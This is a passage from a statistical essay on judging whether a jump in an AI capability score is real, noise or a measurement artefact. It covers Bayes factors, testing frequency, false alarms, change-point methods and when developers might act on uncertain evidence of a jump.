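If τ is 500, a typical jump is hundreds of points, and fewer than 1% of jumps are 6 points or smaller. A residual of 6 would therefore be unusual for a model that jumped, and seeing one lowers the probability of a jump below the evaluator's initial 5%. A very small τ also weakens the evidence, because jumps of about a point are hard to distinguish from noise and too small to explain a residual of 6.

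Cousins (2013), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, traces the effect to the ratio σ/τ, known as the Ockham factor. Once τ is much larger than σ, doubling τ halves the Bayes factor. Cousins notes that this surprises people who know Bayesian methods from estimation. A very wide prior does little harm when they estimate the size of an effect known to exist, because the data soon outweigh it, but its width still matters when they test whether the effect exists, however much data they have.

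The bell curve of jump sizes is also symmetric, so half of its jumps are falls, although a capability jump is by definition a rise. If the 5% base rate covers abrupt changes in both directions, the probability remains 49%. If it covers only rises, the Bayes factor nearly doubles to 36 and the probability becomes 65%. The base rate came from counting rises of about six points, which could justify a still higher probability. If every jump were exactly six points, the Bayes factor would be e^4.5, or about 90, and the probability would be 83%.

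That last figure is valid only if the evaluator chose the jump size before seeing the residual. An evaluator who sets the jump size to match the observed residual will get 83% from any three-sigma residual. The ECI record has two large steps, too few to determine the distribution of jump sizes, so it is better to report a range of probabilities. For σ = 2, any τ from 2 to 20 gives a probability between 26% and 49%. Raising σ from 2 to 3 changes the probability more than varying τ across that range does.

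### Artefacts as a third hypothesis

The calculation so far has treated chance as the only alternative to a real jump, but an undetected change in the test could also have raised the score, and the prior for that shouldn't be tiny. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the records that forecasters use, found that evaluation protocols had changed over time and that new versions of benchmarks didn't always keep the old scale. Even known differences in measurement can make the size of a jump hard to estimate. According to *How good is Mythos?*, Claude Mythos Preview was five to seven months ahead of trend on Anthropic's own index, but only about one or two months ahead when the analysis approximated the public ECI and compared the model with models from all developers.

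Suppose the evaluator has done the obvious checks and still puts the prior probability of an artefact at 10%, with 5% for a jump and 85% for no change. If artefacts are as variable in size as jumps, both give the same height at 6. Multiplying each prior by its height and dividing by the sum gives:

| Hypothesis | Prior | Height at 6 (σ = 2) | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 85% | 0.0022 | 0.0019 | 24% |
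| Artefact | 10% | 0.0398 | 0.0040 | 51% |
| Jump | 5% | 0.0398 | 0.0020 | 25% |

Something other than ordinary noise probably raised the score, but a jump is only half as likely as an artefact. The score can't change that ratio because it is equally probable under either hypothesis. With σ = 1, even if the evaluator ruled out noise entirely, the probability of a jump would be only one in three.

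If artefacts can be larger than jumps, a very large residual is even more likely to be an artefact. A new harness can add tens of points to a benchmark score, so suppose artefacts have a standard deviation of 10 points and jumps still have one of 5. A residual of 15 is then almost nine times as probable under an artefact as under a jump. With the 2-to-1 prior, an artefact is about 17 times as likely as a jump. Physicists reason the same way. Lyons writes that if an experiment seemed to show neutrinos travelling faster than light, people would tend to suspect an undiscovered flaw in the measurement. Bailey reports that an actual six-sigma claim of this kind didn't survive to publication.

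Distinguishing a jump from an artefact requires evidence that is more likely under one than the other. Suppose the evaluator reruns an older model in the new set-up and its score doesn't change. There could still be an artefact, because a change in the set-up may affect only the new model. Say the probability of an unchanged score is 95% without an artefact and 20% with one. Multiplying the posteriors from the table by these figures and rescaling gives 40% for no change, 18% for an artefact and 42% for a jump. The rerun therefore raises the probability of a jump from 25% to 42%. Measuring the new model's score more precisely could not raise it that far.

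### What a second model adds

In the earlier comparison of two hypotheses, jump and no jump, the probability of a jump was 49%. The developer then releases its next model, and the evaluator measures its residual from the old trend line. If the earlier jump was real and progress continued at its old pace, this model should also be well above the line.

The first residual already provides an estimate of the size of the jump, if there was one. The estimate is lower than 6, because some of those points were probably luck:

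expected jump = 6 × τ² / (σ² + τ²) = 6 × 25 / 29 = 5.2 points

This estimate has a standard deviation of 1.9 points. If the jump is real, the second residual should fall around 5.2, with a standard deviation of 2.7 after including the noise in the new score. Without a jump, it should fall around 0 with a standard deviation of 2.

If the second residual is also 6, the Bayes factor from this score alone is 63, and the probability of a jump rises from 49% to about 98%. The second score is much stronger evidence than the first, despite the identical residuals, because the evaluator no longer has to allow for jumps of every possible size. If the second residual is 1, the Bayes factor is 0.26 and the probability falls to about 20%. The probability rises only if the second residual is above 2.5 points.

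*The sceptical Bayes factor for the assessment of replication success* (2020) applies similar reasoning to repeated experiments. It proposes judging a replication by how much better the original study's estimate predicts its result than a sceptic's prior does. Researchers choose the sceptic's prior so that the original result would no longer have been convincing.

The 98% depends on the noise in the two scores being independent, which is doubtful. If the second model is a revision of the first, it shares any luck from the first model's training run. Both residuals also come from the same fitted line, so if the line is too low, both are too high. With eight earlier models, uncertainty in the line made up 38% of the variance of the first prediction. If the noise in the two residuals has a correlation of 0.5, the probability after two 6s is 79% instead of 98%. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a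 Measurement Problem* found another kind of heavy dependence, with many observations coming from a few sources.

An artefact that stays in place would raise both scores, just as a real jump would. After the first score, the posteriors are 24% for no change, 51% for an artefact and 25% for a jump. A second residual of 6 nearly rules out no change, but it leaves an artefact at 66% and a jump at 33%. An evaluator who left artefacts out would report a 98% probability of a jump from the same two scores. A slope change can also put both models above the old line, and two points can't rule that out.

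### When to act on an uncertain jump

A developer may have to decide on safeguards while the probability is still 49%, or 25%. Acting when there was no jump is a false alarm, and carrying on as usual when the jump was real is a miss. If p is the probability of a jump, the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm, and the expected cost of not acting is p × cost of a miss. Acting is cheaper when

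p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If missing a real jump is as bad as acting on a false one, a developer should act when the probability that the jump is real exceeds 50%. If missing a real jump is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, so a developer that thinks the jump has only a 25% chance of being real should still act. It can do so without believing in the jump or saying publicly that one happened. Christian Robert and Judith Rousseau made much the same point about the consequences of a wrong decision in a debate over statistical testing that Cousins quotes.

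The p in the formula is the probability of a real jump, not counting artefacts. Acting on an artefact is also a false alarm, so the developer in the three-hypothesis example should use 25%, not the 76% chance that something other than noise raised the score. Similarly, the harm from a miss should include only what acting would have prevented. If the extra safeguards would stop half of the harm, a miss is effectively 4.5 times as bad as a false alarm, and the threshold rises from 10% to 18%.

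How probable a real jump must be to justify a measure depends on the measure. Rerunning an old model takes little effort, so it is worth doing even when the probability is very low, while delaying a release by six months requires a higher probability. If the release can wait for the results, a developer can take the easy steps first and use what it learns to decide on the more disruptive ones.

Anthropic faced a close call of this kind with Claude Mythos 5. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it judged that Mythos 5 didn't cross its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. Two people could agree that the probability of having crossed such a line is 30% and still disagree about what to do, because they differ on how bad it would be to miss a real crossing or to act on a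 false one. If they both state how bad they think each mistake would be, they can see where they disagree.

### Reporting the prior at which the verdict changes

The answer depends on the 5% prior, which was a guess. The short record of AI progress doesn't rule out 1% or 20%. With σ = 2, a 1% prior gives a 15% probability of a jump, and a 20% prior gives 82%.

The statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1950 to run Bayes' rule backwards in such cases, as Held and colleagues explain. Instead of choosing a prior and computing the posterior, the evaluator chooses the posterior that would change the verdict and computes the prior it requires:

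required prior odds = threshold odds / Bayes factor

Good's example was extrasensory perception, where believers and sceptics will never agree on a prior. If someone correctly guesses three random digits in a row, the Bayes factor for a perfect psychic over a guesser is 1,000. Anyone whose prior odds of psychic ability are below 1 in 1,000 can still think luck is more likely. After 20 correct digits, those prior odds would have to be below 1 in 10²⁰.

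For a residual of 6, the required priors are:

| Assumptions | Bayes factor | Prior needed for 50% | Prior needed for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 2, τ = 5 | 18 | 5.3% | 0.6% |
| σ = 2, t-distributed noise, τ = 5 | 4 | 20% | 2.7% |
| σ = 2, τ = 50 | 3.6 | 22% | 3.0% |
| σ = 3, τ = 5 | 2.2 | 31% | 4.7% |

Readers can compare these figures with their own estimate of how often jumps happen. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a base rate of 5% justifies acting under all four sets of assumptions, though only barely under the last. A base rate of 1% justifies it only under the first. If the decision changes at a base rate of 0.6%, people who disagree about whether the rate is 5% or 10% don't need to settle the question, because both rates lead to the same decision.

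Some statisticians complain that working backwards lets an analyst cheat by picking whatever prior leads to the desired conclusion. The safeguard is to publish the required prior and compare it with a base rate that someone estimated without looking at the new score.

Held and colleagues also describe a version that doesn't require a probability of a jump. They calculate how small a sceptic must believe departures from the trend are to remain unconvinced. For a residual of 6 with σ = 2, the limit is 3.4 points. Someone who was 95% sure in advance that no model's true level would be more than 3.4 points from the line could see this score and still think the model might be exactly on trend. That belief is hard to maintain for the industry as a whole, because two of the 22 steps between records on the ECI were about six points, but it is easier to maintain for a single developer whose models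 have always stayed close to the line.

The evaluator can treat σ in the same way. Lyons credits Cousins with the advice to calculate how much larger the uncertain errors would have to be for a discovery to lose its five-sigma status, and then ask whether errors that large are plausible. With a prior of 5% and τ = 5, the probability of a jump falls below 50% once σ exceeds 1.99, and below 10% once it exceeds 3.06. The eight invented models gave a scatter of 3.1, with an interval from 2.0 to 6.7. Eight models therefore don't give a precise enough estimate of the noise to settle whether the developer should act, even at the low threshold of 10%.

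## How testing frequency and the size of the jump change the verdict

The 5% prior was for one new model. A developer that trains four new models a year, each with a 5% chance of a jump, can expect about 0.2 jumps a year, or one every five years. But it may also score its latest internal version every month or every week, which spreads the same 0.2 expected jumps over many more tests.

### Six points in a week or in a year

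If jumps occur at a constant rate of 0.2 a year, the chance of at least one is 18% in a year, 4.9% in a quarter and 0.4% in a week. Testing more often doesn't make jumps more common, so a jump is less likely in each of the shorter intervals between tests.

A longer gap between tests also contains more ordinary progress, which the evaluator can predict only roughly. Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year and the evaluator knows this rate to within 20%, or 3 points a year. The expected rise is then 7.5 ± 1.5 points over six months and 1.25 ± 0.25 points over one month. If a score also has 2 points of noise, the total uncertainty is √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5 points after six months and just over 2 points after one.

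The table applies both effects to a score 6 points above the trend, with jump sizes that again have a standard deviation of 5 points:

| Time since last test | Prior | Total uncertainty | Bayes factor | Probability of a jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 18% | 3.6 | 1.5 | 24% |
| 6 months | 9.5% | 2.5 | 4.5 | 32% |
| 3 months | 4.9% | 2.1 | 11 | 36% |
| 1 month | 1.7% | 2.0 | 17 | 22% |
| 1 week | 0.4% | 2.0 | 18 | 6% |

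Shorter gaps between tests make the evidence stronger, but below three months the prior falls faster than the Bayes factor rises. A weekly tester who sees one residual of 6 should therefore think a jump is unlikely, with a probability of 6%. However, the next score comes only a week later. If it is also 6 points above the old line and its noise is independent, it has a Bayes factor of 63, as in the earlier example, and the probability of a jump rises to about 81%.

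The constant rate makes sense only if the system changes a little all the time. If jumps come only with new training runs, the prior probability of a jump is 5% in the week of a new model and almost zero in other weeks. If the model hasn't changed at all, the prior is zero, so a high score must come from noise or an artefact.

### False alarms add up

Suppose an evaluator raises an alarm whenever a score is at least two sigma above the trend. Noise alone does this in 2.3% of tests. With independent noise, the chance of at least one false alarm in n tests is

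1 − (1 − 0.023)ⁿ

In a year without a jump, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 9% with quarterly tests and about 70% with weekly tests. Reducing the weekly figure to 9% requires raising the threshold to 2.9 sigma. A jump then has to be 7.5 points, instead of 5.7, to have an 80% chance of being detected from a single score.

In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) measured this problem on language models that mark other models' answers. Each marker repeatedly rescored a fixed set of human-rated answers, and Li checked after every new score whether its marking had shifted. Although nothing had changed, a standard test at the 5% level reported a shift in 75% of the runs on one dataset and 67% on another. When Li did change the marker partway through, the test reported a shift before the change in 16 of 60 runs on the first dataset.

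Li's alternative works like a series of bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and places a bet before seeing each new score, which then multiplies or shrinks the money. If nothing has changed, no strategy makes money on average, and the chance of *ever* reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often someone checks. In Li's experiments, this method raised a false alarm in about 3% of runs.

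The drawback is a slower response to small changes. On the first dataset, Li's method needed a median of 120 items to detect a shift of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 498 for a shift of at most 0.07. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring in general as this trade-off between false alarms and detection delay. It also notes that the old calibration may no longer be valid after a real change. An evaluator who has established a jump shouldn't assume that the old slope and scatter still hold.

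### How many scores a jump needs

An evaluator can detect smaller jumps by comparing the average of several scores before a change with the average of several after it. For the usual 80% power and 5% false positive rate, the number of scores needed on each side is

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ² ≈ 15.7σ² / δ²

where σ is the noise in one score and δ is the size of the jump. A jump of one sigma needs 16 scores on each side, a jump of two sigma needs 4, and a jump of three sigma needs 2. A quarterly tester would wait four years after a one-sigma jump to collect 16 scores, while a weekly tester would have them in under four months.

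These numbers are optimistic, because the formula assumes the evaluator knows σ, the slope and the date of the change. With two scores on each side and a known σ, the chance of detecting a three-sigma jump is 85%. If the evaluator has to estimate σ from the same four scores, the chance falls to about 39%.

Evaluators also need more scores when they don't know the slope, because a jump in the middle of a series looks a lot like a steeper line through the whole series. Estimating the slope from the same scores takes about four times as many scores as when the slope is known, or roughly 63, 16 and 7 on each side for jumps of one, two and three sigma. If the date is also unknown, the evaluator has to try many possible dates, and each one adds another chance of a false alarm.

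### Correlated scores

The formula also counts every score as new information, although weekly versions of one model share much of their luck. If neighbouring scores have a correlation of ρ, and the correlation fades steadily with time, a long series of n scores is worth about

n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, an evaluator needs 48 scores to match 16 independent ones. With 0.8, it takes 144.

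When noise is correlated from one score to the next, false alarms cluster, so a year is less likely to contain any. But a second high score is then much less useful as confirmation of the first. A false two-sigma score has a 2.3% chance of being followed by another if the noise is independent, and about a 43% chance if the correlation is 0.8.

Software engineers have long had to tell real changes in test results from noise. *The Use of Change Point Detection to Identify Software Performance Regressions* (Daly, Brown and colleagues, 2020) describes how the database company MongoDB runs thousands of speed tests on its software, most every 2 or 24 hours. Its detection method handled independent noise well but sometimes reported changes that came from correlated noise, such as gradual variation in rented cloud servers. For this reason, the company also runs "canary" tests, whose results depend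 only on the testing system. If a canary result changes, the engineers distrust the other results from that run and repeat the tests.

An AI evaluator can use an old model as a canary by rerunning it in every round of testing, not only after a surprising score. These regular reruns can reveal artefacts and also brief shifts in the old model's score, which suggest noise that may also affect the new model's score.

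### Many benchmarks at once

Someone who follows 20 benchmarks every week makes 1,040 comparisons a year. With a two-sigma threshold, about 24 of them will raise a false alarm. MongoDB had a similar problem before it adopted its newer method. It flagged any result that changed by more than a fixed percentage, usually 10%, and got about 100 alerts for every useful one.

The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable false alarm rate by the number of comparisons. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year at 5%, each of the 1,040 comparisons gets a limit of 0.005%, which corresponds to a threshold of 3.9 sigma. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than

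0.05 × (its rank) / (number of comparisons)

and accepts everything up to that point. On average, at most 5% of the accepted results should then be false.

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) used this procedure in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*. They had trained small language models to predict whether they could solve a question, and wanted to know whether the training had changed which questions the models could solve. Each model attempted every question 32 times before the training and 32 times after. Of the 4,848 comparisons on mathematics and coding questions, 32 remained statistically significant after the correction, all of them in coding.

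Without the correction, a 5% threshold could have produced up to about 240 false discoveries. The correction lowered the p-value threshold to about 0.0003. At that threshold, a change from 8 to 24 correct answers out of 32 on a question would have been significant, but a change from 9 to 23 would not. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed smaller changes. They also compared checkpoints before and after one kind of training, so their result isn't an estimate of how often capabilities change between releases.

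A simpler measure shows how easily noise can look like change. Yang and colleagues labeled a question solvable if at least one of five attempts succeeded. After the training, 4.5% of these labels had changed, but testing the same checkpoint twice would be expected to change 5.4%.

An evaluator can avoid most of these comparisons by choosing one broad index in advance. This works for a jump in general capability, which should raise many scores at once. But it can easily miss a jump in one skill, because a gain of 20 points on one of 20 equally weighted benchmarks raises the average by only one point.

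### Fast growth between two tests

Sparse testing can also make continuous growth look like a jump. Suppose the index normally rises by 1.25 points a month, but for two months it rises by 5 points a month. Someone who tests only at the start and end of a six-month period that includes the faster growth would see a final score 7.5 points above the trend, the same as after an abrupt 7.5-point jump. A monthly tester would get one score halfway up. That score would be 3.75 points from the level expected just before or just after a sudden jump, which is just under two sigma if the noise is 2 points. A weekly tester would get seven or eight scores during the rise, so even noisy scores could show that it was gradual.

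Releases give only a sparse sample of AI progress, because each one brings months of development to the public at once. Developers can measure progress between releases by testing checkpoints saved during training. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints from Pythia, a family of small open language models. They used ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with 154 checkpoints per run.

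One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability that a model gave to the correct next number stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The jump came at different times in different runs, and on average earlier in larger models. Some of the smaller models never learned the task. Testing only the final models would have shown which ones had the skill, but not that they gained it suddenly.

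Baherwani and colleagues also used the checkpoints to help explain the change. They took the attention patterns (which earlier words a model draws on at each point) from the checkpoint just after the rise and put them into the one just before it, which recovered most of the improvement. These results come from small models and tasks with a single example each, so they are weak evidence of how smoothly a broad index rises during the training of a frontier model.

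Researchers can date a jump without testing every checkpoint. Baherwani and colleagues found that a model didn't lose the skill once it had it, so they could test a checkpoint in the middle, discard the half that couldn't contain the change, and repeat, which takes about eight tests instead of 154. MongoDB's engineers similarly test only some versions of their software, and when they detect a change, they go back and test the versions they skipped. When AI scores are noisy, each checkpoint would need enough attempts to avoid discarding the wrong half.

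Checkpoints can also help estimate the noise. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy on ARC Challenge, a test of science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of models with a billion parameters. The team also trained 20 such models with different starting values or data orders, and found that benchmarks that were noisy from one checkpoint to the next also tended to be noisy between training runs. Averaging over checkpoints reduces the noise between checkpoints, but it can't show whether the whole run was lucky.

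Several small runs could give a developer an early warning that one run at each size would miss. In the addition experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the first successful runs appeared at much smaller sizes than the one at which a typical run succeeded. Testing checkpoints gives less protection against capabilities that appear late in training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues that if a capability can appear after a little more training, tests of earlier checkpoints offer limited assurance about the final model.

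### How late an evaluator notices a dangerous capability

For safety, the important question is often how long a system can be past some danger threshold before anyone notices. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a simple model of this. Danger is a single number that rises over time, and the evaluator's estimate is the highest level that any test has detected. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, then

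chance of having noticed = 1 − e^(−k × excess)

where k is the sensitivity of the tests and the excess is how far the system has moved past the threshold.

In the main example, danger rises by one unit per time step on a scale from 0 to 10, and the threshold is 5. Counting only cases in which the evaluator notices at all, the expected lag is 0.5 steps with sensitive tests and 1.5 steps with tests a quarter as sensitive. Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce these figures. At those sensitivities, the evaluator has an 86% and 39% chance, respectively, of noticing by the time the system is one unit past the threshold.

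The results get much worse if the tests don't extend far enough. When Bova and colleagues cut test sensitivity to 0.1 above level 6, the chance of never noticing the crossing was about 10% with the better tests and 40% with the weaker ones. When the threshold itself was in the poorly tested range, the chance was over 80% for both. But an evaluator who concentrates on tests above the threshold can't see the system approaching it. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current level and tests for more severe dangers.

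They discuss testing frequency only in words, warning that infrequent sampling can lead to sudden surprises. The simplest way to add it is to assume that tests take place at fixed intervals and that the crossing is equally likely at any time between two of them. If the scale has no upper end, the average lag in steps is

1/k + (interval between tests) / 2

Running sensitive tests every four steps gives a lag of 2.5 steps, and running them every step cuts it to 1. The weaker tests give lags of 4 and 2.5 steps on the same two schedules. Running the weaker tests continuously would still leave a lag of 2 steps, the same as running sensitive tests every three steps. Rerunning a weak test doesn't help in this model, because it gives the same result each time.

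Large jumps are easier to detect, provided the tests cover the level the system reaches. If a system suddenly moves three units past the threshold, the next round of tests has a 99.8% chance of detecting the jump at a sensitivity of 2, 78% at 0.5, and only 26% at 0.1. The model has no false positives, so more tests always improve the result. In practice, the evaluator also has to limit false alarms.

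### Comparing testing plans

The last table gives the smallest jump that each plan has an 80% chance of detecting, on an index with 2 points of noise per score. The one-score column limits false alarms to 9% of years and accounts for uncertainty in a slope of 15 points a year. The next two columns compare six months of scores before a change with six months after it, assuming the date of the change and the trend are known. The correlated case assumes a correlation of 0.8 between scores a week apart, and less between scores further apart. In that case, testing weekly instead of monthly barely reduces the smallest detectable jump, though it still dates jumps more precisely.

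| Testing plan | One score | Six months each side, independent noise | Six months each side, correlated noise | Growth that can pass for a jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every six months | 6.3 points | 7.9 points | 7.9 points | Any rise within six months |
| Every quarter | 6.1 points | 5.6 points | 5.7 points | Any rise within three months |
| Every month | 6.6 points | 3.2 points | 4.3 points | Any rise within a month |
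| Every week | 7.5 points | 1.6 points | 4.0 points | Any rise within a week |

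## Testing a whole series for a break

The calculations so far compared new scores with an old trend line, and most of them assumed that the evaluator knew when the change might have happened. With a longer series, the evaluator can instead search for a break point, the date at which the level or slope of the series changes. Some search methods can find only changes in level and others only changes in slope, so the choice of method partly determines whether a break looks like a jump or like faster progress.

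### Two lines that meet at a hinge

The most common method fits two straight lines that meet at the break point:

score = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − T)

Before the break point T, the last term is zero and the score rises by b points a year. After T, it rises by b + c points a year. For any fixed T, ordinary least squares gives the best values of a, b and c. The evaluator tries many dates for T, adds up the squared residuals for each, and keeps the date with the smallest total.

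Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* applies this to 17 models that set records on the ECI between late 2021 and late 2025. Of 5,000 candidate dates, 8 April 2024 fitted best. Before that date the index rose by 8.3 points a year, and after it by 15.5. Epoch AI didn't allow a break near either end of the series. Without that rule, the fitted line could bend just before the last score and pass exactly through it, however lucky that score was.

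A hinge can find a slope change but not a jump, because its two lines have to meet. Take the invented developer whose capability jumped by six points: 100, 104, 108, 112, 122, 126, 130, 134. A single line through all eight scores rises by 5.1 points per release and misses them by only 1.7 points or so, although the true pace was 4 throughout. The best hinge reduces the squared residuals by just 12%. To find the jump, the evaluator has to add a step:

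score = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − T) + d·(0 before T, 1 from T on)

This fits perfectly with b = 4, c = 0 and d = 6. In a real series, c measures the slope change and d measures the jump.

### Is the break worth its extra parameters?

Every added term improves the fit, even when it only follows the noise. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) charges for each one:

BIC = n·ln(RSS / n) + k·ln(n)

Here n is the number of scores, RSS is the sum of squared residuals and k is the number of parameters. A lower BIC is better. A straight line has two parameters and a hinge has four, because it adds a second slope and a break date. With 17 scores, each parameter adds 2.8 to the BIC, so the hinge has to lower the RSS term by at least 5.7 to improve on the line. In Epoch AI's fit, the hinge lowered that term by about 9 by cutting the RSS by roughly 42%, and the BIC fell from 50.4 to 47.0.

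Raising e to half the difference in BIC gives an approximate Bayes factor, which Epoch AI puts at 5.7 in favour of the break. Someone who started with even odds would now think a break 85% likely, and someone who started with odds of 1 to 4 for a break would think it 59% likely.

Epoch AI also resampled the data 2,000 times. The hinge had the lower BIC in about 80% of the resampled datasets. The 90% ranges were 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio of the slopes and March 2023 to August 2024 for the break date. The evidence for a change is therefore stronger than the evidence for its size or date.

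BIC may also penalize the break too lightly here. It treats the break date as an ordinary parameter, but searching through thousands of dates makes it more likely that noise will look like a bend at one of them. The hinge was compared only with a straight line, so a smoothly accelerating curve might have fit just as well.

### Watching for a change as scores arrive

A hinge describes a series in hindsight. The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, is for someone who wants an alarm soon after a change. It keeps a running total of the residuals from the old line:

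new total = max(0, old total + residual / σ − 0.5)

Subtracting 0.5 pulls the total back toward zero as long as nothing has changed. The evaluator raises an alarm when the total passes a limit, often 4. Suppose six releases have residuals of 0.3, −0.7, 2, 1, 2 and 1.7 times σ. The total goes 0, 0, 1.5, 2, 3.5, 4.7, so the alarm comes at the sixth release, although no single residual was above 2σ. The total was last at zero after the second release, which suggests that the change began with the third.

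With independent, bell-shaped noise, these settings produce a false alarm about once in 340 tests and detect a one-sigma jump after about 8 tests. Checking each score on its own, with a threshold that gives the same false alarm rate, would take about 25 tests to detect that jump. For a three-sigma jump, both methods take about two tests, so CUSUM mainly helps with small, lasting changes.

The total responds to both jumps and slope changes, since both leave a run of positive residuals. It also depends heavily on the line fitted to the earlier models. For the developer with eight earlier models, if the fitted slope were too low by one standard error, an error of ordinary size, the total would pass 4 at the seventh new release even if later scores had no noise and the true pace never changed.

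Ryan Adams and David MacKay's *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007) offers probabilities instead of an alarm. Their method keeps track of the run length, the number of scores since the last change. When a new score arrives, each possible run either continues or gives way to a new one. In a simple version, the weights are:

run continues = old probability of the run × (1 − H) × probability of the new score, given that run

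new run starts = H × probability of the new score after a change

H is the base rate of changes per score. Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights gives the new probabilities.

For one surprising score, this is the same calculation as before, so with the 5% base rate and σ = 2, a residual of 6 gives a 49% probability that a new run has started. If the next residual is also 6, there is a 95% probability that the change came with the first score, 3% that it came with the second and 2% that nothing changed. The method therefore estimates both whether a change happened and when.

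If the evaluator models each run of scores as a constant distance from the old line, a slope change will look like a string of small jumps. If each run is modeled as a line with its own slope, the method can find both jumps and slope changes, but it needs at least three scores after a change to measure how well the new line fits, because any two points lie on a line.

| Method | Jump | Slope change |
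|---|---|---|
| Hinge | No | Yes |
| Hinge with a step | Yes | Yes |
| CUSUM | Yes, but can't tell it from a slope change | Yes, but can't tell it from a jump |
| Bayesian online method, one level per run | Yes | Looks like repeated jumps |
| Bayesian online method, one line per run | Yes | Yes |

Software companies use tools of this kind every day. MongoDB's tool splits a series at each possible point and compares the differences between results on opposite sides with the differences between results on the same side. Daly and colleagues explain that the tool needs at least three results from the change onward, so it can't detect a change at the newest result, and that alerts usually came five or six days after the change. Over three months in 2019, it flagged 178 versions of the software, and engineers thought more than two-thirds of them worth tracking. Some change points moved or disappeared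 as more results came in.

*Hunter* (Fleming, Kołaczkowski and colleagues, 2023) describes a variant from the database company DataStax that can find changes in series of only four to seven results. In one series, programmers accidentally slowed the software and fixed it eleven days later. The original algorithm, which judges significance by randomly shuffling the data, found this episode in only 15 of 30 runs on the same data. The variant uses a t-test instead and found it every time. Software speed is normally flat, so a tool designed for it would treat ordinary AI progress as a change. AI evaluators should therefore subtract the trend before using such a tool.

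### A simulated acceleration

Ho and colleagues tested how quickly fitting a hinge could detect faster AI progress. They simulated capability rising steadily and then, for example from the start of 2027, rising two, four or eight times as fast, while new benchmarks kept getting harder at the old pace. In a typical set-up, 600 models came out over ten years, and each took a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. They dropped scores close to 0% or 100%, estimated the models' capabilities from the rest, and fitted a hinge to the models that set records. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the break exceeded the slope before it by a chosen factor.

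At moderate noise, the method detected a doubled rate within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, and raising it from half to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference, possibly because very few scores determine the new slope in the first months, so the estimate varies widely and can cross the threshold by chance.

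When Ho and colleagues ran the method on series without any acceleration, it falsely reported one 38% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the series.

Suppose that 5% of such series contain a real acceleration, and assume that the method detects 90% of those. Of 1,000 series, 50 contain an acceleration, and the method raises an alarm for 45 of them. It also raises an alarm for 361 (38%) of the other 950, so only 45 of the 406 alarms, or 11%, are real. That share would be 25% with a false alarm rate of 14%, and 8% with a rate of 54%. For an alarm to be more likely right than wrong, the false alarm rate would have to be below 4.7%. The absence of an alarm is more informative, since it lowers the probability of an acceleration from 5% to 0.8%.

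Ho and colleagues call the method ad hoc and recommend it only for flagging possible accelerations to investigate further. On the real data, they found a break in April 2024, after which the frontier rose 1.95 times as fast (0.689 units a year on their scale, up from 0.352). They required a factor of 2, so this fell just short of counting as a detection. That rule is odd for this purpose, because even if the rate really doubles, an unbiased estimate of the ratio will fall below 2 about half the time. When they added the sparse data from before 2023, the break moved to the middle of 2024 and the ratio fell to about 1.7.

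### Eight curves on four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares a straight line with seven alternatives on each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The first alternative is either a straight line or a hinge, whichever has the lower BIC. The second fits separate lines to reasoning models, such as o1, and to all other models. The other five are smooth curves, ranging from one that accelerates very gently to one that reaches infinity on a particular date.

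Epoch AI compared the curves by how well they predicted scores that weren't used to fit them. For the ECI, it first fitted every curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured the errors on later models. It then added the next model to the fitting data, refitted the curves and measured the errors again, repeating this until the data ran out. The main measure, which Epoch AI chose in advance, was the average error over the six months after each cutoff. A curve that bends to follow noise will usually predict badly, so this method doesn't need BIC's penalty for extra parameters. But the successive tests share most of their data and cover the same few years, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would.

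More frequent releases can also make progress appear to speed up. Suppose the best system inside the laboratories improves by one point a month. If developers release models every six months, the best public model is three months behind on average. If they switch to monthly releases, the average lag falls to about two weeks. Public scores then rise about 2.5 points above their old trend, although the systems inside the laboratories are improving no faster than before.

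To allow for this, Epoch AI repeated the analysis with a value for every day, drawing a straight line from each record to the next. This avoids giving extra weight to frequent releases or leaving long flat stretches between rare ones. It also tried carrying each record forward unchanged until the next one, and using only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The broad conclusions were the same each time.

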